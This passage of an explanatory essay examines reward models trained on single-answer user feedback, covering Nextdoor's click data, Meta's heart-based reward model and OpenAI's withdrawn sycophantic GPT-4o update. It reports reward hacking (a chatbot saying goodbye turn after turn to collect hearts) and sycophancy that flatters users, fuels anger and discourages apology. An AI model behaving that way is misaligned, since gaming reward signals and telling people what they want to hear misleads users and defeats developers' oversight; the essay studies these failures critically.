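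The difference between a model's place in the chatbot ranking and its place in Agent Arena does not isolate the effect of the evaluation mode, because the two rankings involve different tasks and users, and an agent's success also depends on its tools. The conversations that Arena turns into battles are a better starting point, because the people in them came for a single answer. Arena could show some of these users one answer from a randomly chosen model and others two, and ask both groups to rate each answer on the same scale. Only the mode would then differ, while the prompts, people and models would be alike on average.

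## Learning from users who saw one answer: Nextdoor, Meta and GPT-4o

Companies already collect judgements from people who saw only one answer, whenever ordinary users click a link, add a reaction or press a thumbs-up button. A developer can train a reward model on these signals instead of on raters' choices. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, made an early attempt. It emails users posts they might want to read, one per email, and had always used the first few words of the post as the subject line. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to generate better subject lines with ChatGPT.

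### Pairs that no reader saw

ChatGPT's subject lines were often more informative, but fewer people clicked on them. For one post, Nextdoor's old rule produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", which cuts off before the reader learns what the petition is for. ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", and its click rate was 56% of the other line's. Zeng and colleagues think it looked like marketing. It may also have told people enough that they saw no need to open the post.

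To collect training data, Nextdoor split the recipients of each post into two groups. One group received a subject line written by the old rule, which used the first words of the post, and the other received ChatGPT's line. The researchers divided the click rate for ChatGPT's line by the click rate for the old rule's line. They recorded a win for ChatGPT if the ratio was above 1.10 and a win for the old rule if it was below 0.90. They dropped posts with ratios in between and posts sent fewer than 300 times. That left about 50,000 examples, and ChatGPT's line won 40% of them.

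These examples look just like the data that paid raters produce, with a winner and a loser for each post. But no recipient saw both lines or said that one was better. Each person saw one line, and the comparison took place afterwards in Nextdoor's records. Data in pairs can therefore come from separate evaluation, and a developer who wants to use the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't have to show anyone two answers side by side. (An inbox does show other emails, so people could compare a subject line with those, though not with its rival.)

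Comparing two subject lines for the same post also controls for the post's topic. A post about a fire will probably attract more clicks than one about a car wash, whatever the subject line, so raw click rates partly reflect the topic. But like raters' comparisons, the pairs no longer show how well either line did in absolute terms.

The labels are also noisy. Suppose each line goes to 300 people and 5% of them click. Each line then gets about 15 clicks, and a result of 17 to 15 is enough to declare a winner. If the two lines were equally good, luck would produce a winner about three times in four. Much of this noise averages out over 50,000 examples, but it still limits a reward model's measured accuracy on labels of the same kind.

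Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model to score a single subject line and another to choose between two. The best version of the scoring model picked the winning line 66.9% of the time, and the best version of the comparison model picked it 65.0% of the time. GPT-3.5, without training on clicks, picked it 42.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Nextdoor used the scoring model to choose between ChatGPT's subject line and the first words of the post, then tested the result on its users.

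| Subject line | Change in sessions compared with the old rule |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes its own line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts a line from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between the extracted line and the first words | +1% |

The last version also increased weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Much of its advantage over ChatGPT alone came from falling back on the old rule. The reward model identified only 37% of the cases in which ChatGPT's line actually won, but when it picked ChatGPT's line, it was right 67% of the time.

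Two attempts to improve the subject lines further failed. In the first, ChatGPT wrote five lines and Nextdoor sent the one with the highest reward. This increased the average score by 42% in offline tests but showed no further gain with real users. Zeng and colleagues suggest that noise from how this experiment stored subject lines may have hidden an improvement. In the second, they fine-tuned a smaller language model on the winning lines. It mostly learned to copy the first words of the post, and its average score was only 0.4% higher than ChatGPT's, so Nextdoor kept ChatGPT.

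The study doesn't show that clicks train a better reward model than raters do, because nobody asked raters to compare the same subject lines side by side. Clicks also measure curiosity rather than satisfaction, because people click before they read the post. "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" easily beat "Good morning neighbors", but that doesn't show whether readers found the post worth opening.

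Nextdoor's system has a safeguard against changes in people's tastes, which a set of paid ratings from last year can't reveal. It keeps one group of users on the old rule and another on ChatGPT's lines, and checks the reward model's predictions against their clicks every day. If accuracy drops by more than 10%, Nextdoor retrains the model.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

People who react to a chatbot's message have at least read it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on users' reactions to messages from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They do this for only about one message in a thousand.

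The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. People who enjoy a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't prove that a chatbot can keep users by earning more hearts.

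The reward model reads the conversation and one answer, then estimates the probability of a heart. Its loss depends on what the user did:

loss = −log P(heart), if the user gave a heart

loss = −log(1 − P(heart)), if the user did not

Like regression on ratings, this loss fixes the zero point of the scores. However, hearts were so rare that the researchers raised their share of the training data from 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111. A predicted 10% chance of a heart therefore corresponds to about 0.1% among real users, and a predicted 50% chance to about 0.9%.

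A bigger problem is that training treats every message without a heart as a negative example, whether the user hated it, liked it or never knew the button existed.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on separate yes-or-no labels could rank two answers to the same prompt. They took a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap narrowed with more data. But the labels still came from joint evaluation, because the people who made the original choices had seen both answers. Nextdoor's pairs, by contrast, came from separate evaluation. The test therefore shows that the format of the labels matters little, but it can't show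 whether joint and separate evaluation lead to different results.

Meta's own users provide more direct evidence about single answers. The researchers took ten versions of the chatbot that had already been through A/B tests, had each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in the A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful for deciding which version to release. The scores forecast how people respond to an answer they see alone, rather than how they vote between two answers in Arena.

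The reward model is less informative about individual messages. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two messages came from different conversations. If people give more hearts in chats about friendship than in chats about spreadsheets, a model can do well on this test by recognising the topic, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

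### What the hearts rewarded

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, all using the same reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The heart model had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Meta randomly assigned users to one version and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The table combines that test's results with the researchers' other measurements.

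| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although the same person may have sent many of them.

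Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as falling 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula and its scores have no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the gap of 0.25 between the first and third versions applied to every prompt, raters comparing the two would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time.

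So users who saw one answer gave more hearts to a model that raters would probably like less in a side-by-side comparison. This isn't good evidence of a preference reversal, because hearts and helpfulness scores measure different things, and the helpfulness scores came from a reward model, not from people.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Length hardly changed, partly because the researchers had checked that the heart model didn't favour long answers. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at telling true statements from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Meta relied on the separate safety model to counter this.

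The versions trained on hearts also tended to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score through a superficial feature instead of by improving. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a conversation. Those hearts may have been for the earlier answers rather than the goodbye.

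Comparing two answers to the same message partly protects against this error. Both answers come at the same point in the conversation, so a goodbye gets no credit for the good advice before it. Nextdoor's pairs had the same advantage, because both subject lines belonged to the same post. A developer can therefore randomly assign different answers to users in similar situations, which keeps the benefits of pairs without returning to side-by-side judging. This is harder for a chatbot than for a newsletter, because hundreds of people received the same Nextdoor post but few conversations are exactly alike.

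As another remedy, Han and colleagues suggest that future work reward hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. The published results of the live test cover hearts but don't show whether the more cheerful versions kept more users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

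OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the flattery, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a model, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

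OpenAI does not attribute the flattery only to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make the problem worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter post earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

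An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.2 points higher. The candid answer still leads by 0.1 if OpenAI adds only one new signal, but if it adds both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training makes flattery more likely.

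OpenAI's tests did not stop the update from being released. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. An A/B test with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

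OpenAI's account doesn't show that the GPT-4o update passed separate evaluation but would have failed joint evaluation. The company's A/B tests combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and patterns of use with people's preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and OpenAI hasn't said how the update did on each. Users may well have liked the model, as the A/B test indicated, but the test's metrics didn't show in enough detail whether the model was telling them what they wanted to hear.

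The expert testers may have noticed something because they had a standard to judge by. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Knowing the Model Spec and earlier versions of the model could have helped them, just as knowing the range of exam scores helped Hsee's students, while an ordinary user had only the pleasant answer to go on.

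OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and send some updates first to volunteers willing to give feedback. OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback, and let users choose from several default personalities.

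### Who presses the button

Users can give feedback on one answer without the artificial task of comparing two, but most don't give any. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, an A/B test would need about 1.6 million messages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in hearts. Few companies have that much traffic, and fewer still have enough to test a single topic separately, such as tax questions.

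The people who respond are also not typical. Suppose 10,000 people each receive a plain answer. It satisfies 8,000 of them, and 1% of these press thumbs up. Of the 2,000 who are dissatisfied, 2% press thumbs down. That makes 80 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, an approval rate of 67%, although the answer satisfied 80% of the people who received it.

Now suppose the company makes the chatbot more effusive. Of the next 10,000 people, 1,000 are delighted, 6,000 are satisfied and 3,000 are dissatisfied. Delighted people press thumbs up 20% of the time, and the others behave as before. The company now counts 260 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, so approval rises to 81% even though the share of people who are at least satisfied falls from 80% to 70%. A reward model trained on the thumbs would score the effusive version higher.

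A company can reduce this distortion by asking a random sample of users for a rating and gently reminding those who don't respond. It then learns much more about the majority of users, who don't usually volunteer ratings, though some people will still ignore the request.

Votes on public question-and-answer sites provide far more feedback. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, then asked language models to write answers for different levels of popularity. The models' answers for higher levels contained more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among real answers, the more popular ones were more likely to use emotional appeal and memorable wording, and slightly less likely to include explicit reasoning.

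In a separate test, 100 people compared AI answers with matched answers from the sites and said which they would rather like or endorse. AI answers written without examples or later revision won 60.4% of these comparisons. Participants in this test and voters on the sites thus seem to favour different things, but the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of seeing one answer, because Reddit voters usually have a whole page of answers in view. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared and how many people saw it, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as signs of engagement, not as direct measurements of preference.

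### Flattery without a rival answer

Better sampling wouldn't help if users sincerely rated flattering answers higher. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 participants, each of whom interacted with only one AI. The journal Science later published the work, according to *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

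The first experiment used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all four, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said the opposite. Each of the 804 participants imagined being in one of the disputes and read one reply, either GPT-4o's reassurance or a version in the same style that told them they were in the wrong. The reassurances came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, about five months before the April update, so flattery did not begin with that update.

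In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the other half. The table shows the difference the flattering chatbot made, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
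|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People therefore gave higher ratings to the AI that made them less willing to apologise or change. For the real conflicts, the difference in rated quality was a modest 0.46 points, and the published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A random participant from the flattered group would give a higher rating than one from the other group only about 59% of the time. But as with lists, training could turn a small average advantage into a strong tendency to flatter.

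The design may exaggerate the appeal of flattery because it compared the flattering AI with one that told people they were wrong. Part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. People might have rated a neutral chatbot that asked about the other person's side as highly as the flattering one.

Participants also seemed unable to tell that the flattering AI was one-sided. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as people who had talked to the critical one did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found a stronger effect, with people seeing flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People enjoyed the flattering chatbots because of the validation, but their opinions became more extreme because of the one-sided choice of facts.

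This fits the evaluability hypothesis, because a person who sees only one answer can easily notice praise but not what the answer leaves out. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

People give lower ratings to some kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates flattery into components, such as obsequiousness (fawning), excitement and uncritical agreement. The more obsequious people found a chatbot, the worse they rated its information, with correlations of about −0.3. The correlation was positive for excitement (0.26) and close to zero for uncritical agreement. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, training on single ratings would discourage obvious fawning, encourage excitement and have little effect on uncritical agreement.

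Side-by-side judging may not solve the problem either. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. They had all just tried the alternatives, so a lack of comparison doesn't explain their preference.

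The reasons people gave for their choices suggest the question they are asked matters as much as how the answers are presented. People who chose the flattering AI tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity. If the researchers had asked which AI gave the fairest advice, the flattering one might have lost.

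Even long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI plans to give more weight, can fail to reflect harm. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, they may lose a friend, blame the friend and remain entirely satisfied with the chatbot.
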